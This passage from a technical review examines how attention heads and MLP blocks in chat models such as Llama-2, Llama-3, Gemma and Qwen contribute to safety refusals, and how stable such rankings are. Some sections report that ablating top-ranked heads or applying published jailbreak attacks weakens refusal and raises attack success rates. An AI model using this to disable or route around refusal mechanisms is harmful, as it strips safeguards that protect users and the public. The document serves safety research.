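*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* ranks heads separately for each prompt, so it is easy to count how often a head reappears near the top. Some heads were among Llama-2's top 50 for all 50 AdvBench prompts. A randomly chosen head would be in the top 50 for two or three of them. The paper names four of the heads that appeared every time, two in layer 12 and two in layer 16.

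However, this score measures how much a head writes along the refusal direction without comparing against harmless prompts. A head that writes the same large amount for every prompt would always make the top 50, even though its output would carry no information about harm. Ranking the heads on 50 harmless prompts as well would show how many of the heads that always make the top 50 behave this way.

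The prompts are also very similar, and nearly all are short English requests that openly state a harmful aim. Zhou and colleagues' direct check used two sets of 100 prompts, and the projection study took its 50 from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates. Agreement across these prompts suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on whether the user asks about fraud or weapons, but the same heads might not matter for a request in another language, inside a long document or late in a conversation.

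The phrasing of a request seems to affect the scores of the top-ranked heads, and it can change their order even when the request's aim stays the same. The projection study summed the scores of the eight highest-ranked heads on plain harmful requests and on versions altered by several published attacks. The total was consistently lower for the altered versions. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one attack raised the score of one leading head while reducing another's almost to zero.

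The text around the request may also matter. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2 bare requests, the attack success rate rose as they ablated more of the top-ranked heads. It also rose when they used their plain query-and-answer template, but not consistently with the number of heads ablated. They suspect that some components respond to the format. Computing the top ten heads with and without Llama-2's official chat template would test this.

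### Heads that also serve other behaviours

Models also decline questions when they don't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these "I don't know" refusals with safety refusals, using 213 groups of four prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something invented and another asks for something harmful or private. Each of these has a nearly identical version that the model should answer. All four prompts share a topic and format, such as asking how to find someone's phone number.

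This design avoids the problem of heads that write the same thing on every prompt, because the score subtracts what a head writes on the answerable partner:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(o_h(x_i^{\text{refuse}}) - o_h(x_i^{\text{answer}})\big) \cdot \hat{d},$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output at the last prompt token and $\hat{d}$ is a refusal direction scaled to length one. Son and colleagues computed one score per head for each kind of refusal, in versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B that they had trained further on both kinds.

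Most heads scored close to zero for both kinds of refusal. Heads with strong scores tended to score highly for both, though smaller groups scored highly for only one. A list of "safety heads" from these models would therefore include many that are also active in "I don't know" responses. The models' extra training could have created some of this overlap, although the two refusal directions were already similar in the original models.

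The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they matched best, across the six original and retrained models. A similarity of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, which is wide enough to allow real differences between them. The result is therefore compatible with the finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that safety refusals have their own direction.

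Son and colleagues found that ablating the five heads that wrote most strongly along the shared direction lowered the projection onto that direction more than ablating random heads did. Inserting the five heads' outputs into runs on answerable prompts raised the projection. But the researchers had selected these heads because they wrote along that direction, so both tests are nearly circular. The tests also measured the projection rather than the replies, so they don't show that the same heads are necessary for both kinds of refusal.

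The overlap may be uneven. A classifier trained to separate harmful requests from their partners was 80% to 86% accurate on the "I don't know" prompts. A classifier trained on the "I don't know" prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful requests and their partners, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that a head ranking based on safety refusals would transfer better to "I don't know" refusals than the reverse, but the evidence is indirect because the classifiers used the whole residual stream.

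Another study links refusal heads to false answers. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that push it towards hallucination, meaning false statements. They gave the model a question with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, ablated one head and computed

$$C_h = \log\frac{P(y^-)}{P_{-h}(y^-)} - \log\frac{P(y^+)}{P_{-h}(y^+)},$$

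where $P_{-h}$ is the probability without head $h$. If removing a head lowers the log-probability of the false answer by 0.5 and that of the true answer by 0.1, the head scores 0.4. They did this with 800 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Then they repeated it with 157 harmful requests, with a refusal and a harmful answer as the two options.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the overlap between the two groups of heads "notable" but give no count. They then ablated the top 20 overlapping heads, so the groups share at least 20. That number means little without the sizes of the groups, because two random groups of about 143 heads each from the model's 1,024 would also share about 20 on average.

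Two features of the experiment could have inflated the overlap. Both sets of questions asked the model to reply with only "A" or "B", so a head that helps it choose a letter could score highly on both. Mahmoud and colleagues also picked the 157 requests because steering the model against hallucination had made it answer them, so truthfulness and refusal were already connected in these cases. Testing two-option questions on an unrelated subject and an unselected set of harmful requests would show how much overlap remains.

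Ablating the 20 heads raised the attack success rate, but Mahmoud and colleagues also increased the relative contribution of other heads and did not report a comparison with random heads. In a later, better-controlled experiment, they trained the model on commonsense questions mixed with 10% harmful examples while blocking changes along refusal features extracted from the overlapping heads. The trained model gave harmful answers to 4% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 40% when they blocked changes along random features instead. The overlapping heads therefore probably carry information that supports refusal, whether or not the overlap is larger than chance.

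### Resampling the prompts

Even a new sample of the same kind of prompt will produce a slightly different ranking. Bootstrapping estimates the size of this difference without new prompts. Starting from 256 measured pairs, it draws 256 at random with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It then ranks the heads by their average effect over the drawn pairs and compares the resulting ranking with the original. Repeating this many times shows how much the ranking depends on which prompts were in the set.

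Suppose a head's effect varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its average over 256 pairs then has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{256} = 0.025$, and the difference between two such heads has a standard error of about 0.035 if their errors are independent. Two heads that average 0.30 and 0.28 will swap places in about 29% of resamples, while two that average 0.30 and 0.10 will almost never swap.

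Nguyen and colleagues ran 1,000 resamples for each of nine models, made by training three base models to refuse in three different ways. They ranked heads and MLP blocks from the five layers with the strongest effects. In the table, "top five" is the share of resamples in which the component originally ranked first stayed among the first five. The next column is the average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones.

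| Model | Training | First-place component | Top five | Correlation with resamples | Estimated correlation between two new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | Head, layer 30 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation with reasoning | MLP, layer 31 | 99.8% | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | MLP, layer 29 | 95.9% | 0.63 | About 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation | MLP, layer 40 | 79.0% | 0.45 | About 0 |
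| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation with reasoning | MLP, layer 39 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference | MLP, layer 38 | 81.1% | 0.39 | About 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | MLP, layer 32 | 100% | 0.79 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation with reasoning | MLP, layer 31 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference | MLP, layer 32 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.7 |

The last column is a rough calculation from Nguyen and colleagues' figures. It is lower because every resample comes from the original pairs and inherits their quirks. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true effects across components and $\sigma^2$ the variance due to sampling error. The original averages have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, and resampling adds another $\sigma^2$. The correlation between the original and a resample, and the correlation between two independent samples, are then

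$$\rho_{\text{boot}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = 2 - \frac{1}{\rho_{\text{boot}}^2}.$$

If every component had the same true effect, $\rho_{\text{new}}$ would be zero but $\rho_{\text{boot}}$ would still be about 0.71, so noise alone could produce a bootstrap correlation of 0.7. The formula assumes equal error for all components and treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, so the last column gives only the approximate size of the drop. The three lowest bootstrap figures are below the value for noise alone, which can happen when a few components have nearly identical averages or a few prompt pairs have extreme effects.

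Gemma's rankings under imitation and preference training are probably unstable because all the tested components had nearly the same positive effect on average, so small changes reorder them. In these two models, components ranked second or lower stayed in the top five in fewer than half of the resamples. Yet in all nine models, the confidence intervals of the top-ranked components excluded zero. We can therefore be fairly certain that these components affect refusal, but in some models we can't be as sure which of them affects it most.

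None of these figures applies directly to a ranking of all the heads in a model. Most heads have effects near zero, so a full ranking would probably be less stable than a ranking of preselected strong components. The very top could still be reliable, as it was for the head ranked first in the table.

Bootstrapping also misses variation between runs, because it reuses the results of a single run. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues ran the preference-trained Gemma twice, 7% of harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. To find out how much this variation changes the ranking, researchers would have to repeat the entire measurement.

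The refusal direction was more stable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts used to compute it, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was between 0.7 and 0.8. In most models, a change in the direction is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a projection score changes between samples.

### Chat models with the same base

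Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 share a base model. Fine-tuning changes a head's weights but not its position, so researchers can compare the two models head by head. On MaliciousInstruct, Zhou and colleagues found substantial overlap between the models' ten top-ranked heads, both when ablating with uniform attention and when ablating with value scaling.

The overlap under value scaling is surprising because Llama-2's value-scaling list looked mostly like noise, and random noise in one model shouldn't reappear in another. Value scaling may instead detect real differences in how heads process particular prompts. Both models would have inherited these differences from their base, and the differences would have little to do with refusal.

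Zhou and colleagues attribute the overlap to pre-training. They cite the hybrid model that kept refusing with the base model's attention parameters, but that result doesn't show whether the same heads rank highest in the hybrid or the base model. The dataset-level score doesn't require refusals, so an experimenter could compute it for both models and compare the rankings. If the base model's top ten heads matched those of the chat models, the case for pre-training would be much stronger.

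Two chat models are a small sample, and they may have learned from similar examples. Nguyen and colleagues had more control because they trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B themselves. They used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts for both kinds of imitation training, and for preference training a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety data.

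In Llama, one head suppressed refusal under all three training methods, most strongly after plain imitation. The consistent direction of its effect suggests that the head's role comes at least partly from the base model. But its importance relative to other components depended on the training. It was the most influential component after plain imitation, while MLP blocks ranked first under the other two methods.

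Gemma changed more. Its heads promoted refusal after imitation and preference training but had almost no influence after training with reasoning, with effects between −0.09 and 0.08. After reasoning training, one late MLP block had an effect of −0.44 and another +0.25. A list of refusal heads from one of these Gemma models could therefore be nearly useless for another, even though both have the same base.

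In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under every method. Late blocks promoted refusal after imitation and preference training, but after training with reasoning, the top-ranked block suppressed it (effect of −0.36).

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning creates a distinct refusal mechanism. Consistent with this, the refusal directions from plain imitation and preference training were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning. However, the reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen write out their thinking before they answer. If the experimenters read the logit difference at the end of the prompt, they compared refusing and complying tokens when the model was about to produce neither. Some of the apparent difference between mechanisms could then come from the measurement. This is less of a concern for Llama, which often refused direct harmful requests without any written reasoning.

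The preference-trained models are harder to compare because they differ in data as well as method. The models also don't refuse equally well. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones, the attack success rate in Llama was 34.3% after plain imitation, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% after preference training. A change in the ranking might reflect how strongly a model refuses rather than how it learned to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only one trained model for each combination, so they can't tell an effect of the method from ordinary variation between training runs. Training each model again with another random seed would separate the two.

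### Matching heads between separately trained models

Head numbers don't correspond across models trained from different random initial weights. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer changes their numbers but not what the model computes. A layer with 32 heads has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ equivalent orders, and the initial weights determine which one a model ends up with.

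A head in one model might still have a counterpart under a different number in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested this by training the same small models from different random seeds. They trained 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers, making 50 copies of each smaller configuration and 5 of each 12-layer one. The largest had 124 million parameters, far fewer than the chat models used in refusal research.

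To look for a counterpart, they compared where heads attend. For head $h$ in copy $m$, they took its attention weights on a prompt and computed the cosine similarity with those of every head $h'$ in the same layer of another copy $n$. They averaged the similarities over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of 100 prompts, kept the best match and averaged again over the other copies:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(A_h^{m}(p), A_{h'}^{n}(p)\big),$$

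where $N$ is the number of copies and $A$ is the table of attention weights.

In an 8-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most heads without a close match in the same layer had none in other layers either. Longer prompts made the heads look less alike.

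The instability also depended on the training algorithm. Bali and colleagues mostly compared Adam, a standard method for updating weights, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In the deeper models, AdamW made heads considerably more stable without making predictions noticeably worse. Developers of large language models commonly use AdamW, so the results with Adam may overstate the problem for chat models.

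In other respects the scores probably make heads look too similar. Each head is scored against its best match, and several heads can share the same match. Many heads also put most of their attention on the first token, which raises their similarity even if they attend differently to the tokens that matter. Suppose two heads give the first token a weight of 0.8, and one puts the remaining 0.2 on a harmful word while the other puts it on a comma. Their similarity is $0.64/0.68 = 0.94$, although only one could detect harm. The comparison also ignores what heads copy, so two heads with identical attention could write different information.

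Bali and colleagues' results suggest which refusal heads are least likely to have counterparts, although they didn't study refusal itself. If the pattern they found continues in models more than 50 times larger than those they studied, which nobody has shown, the least stable range in a 32-layer model would be roughly layers 13 to 26. Many of the Llama-2 heads identified by projection and path patching are in or near that range, while the layer-2 head found by uniform attention is far outside it.

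The residual stream was more stable across copies than the heads that write to it. Different sets of heads can apparently produce similar internal vectors. That may be why Arditi and colleagues found a usable refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, while attempts to describe refusal by individual heads have given varied results.

Researchers can compare what heads do and where they are even when head numbers don't match across models. In all six of Chu and colleagues' models, detection heads were mainly in early and middle layers and refusal heads in late ones. The top heads in the projection study were mainly in the middle and upper layers of all four models tested.

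Other comparisons show less agreement. The five heads that Son and colleagues found most aligned with both kinds of refusal were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but between 12% and 60% of the way through in Gemma. Gemma isn't necessarily an exception to Chu and colleagues' pattern, because the two groups used different prompts and scores, and Chu and colleagues didn't include Gemma among their six models.

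Comparing refusal heads across copies of one model trained from different random seeds would be more informative than comparing models from different developers, which also differ in data, size and training. Bali and colleagues mention a family of Pythia models that other researchers trained from nine random seeds. Giving each copy the same safety training and ranking its heads with the same score would show whether refusal depends on similar heads in every copy or on different heads in each.
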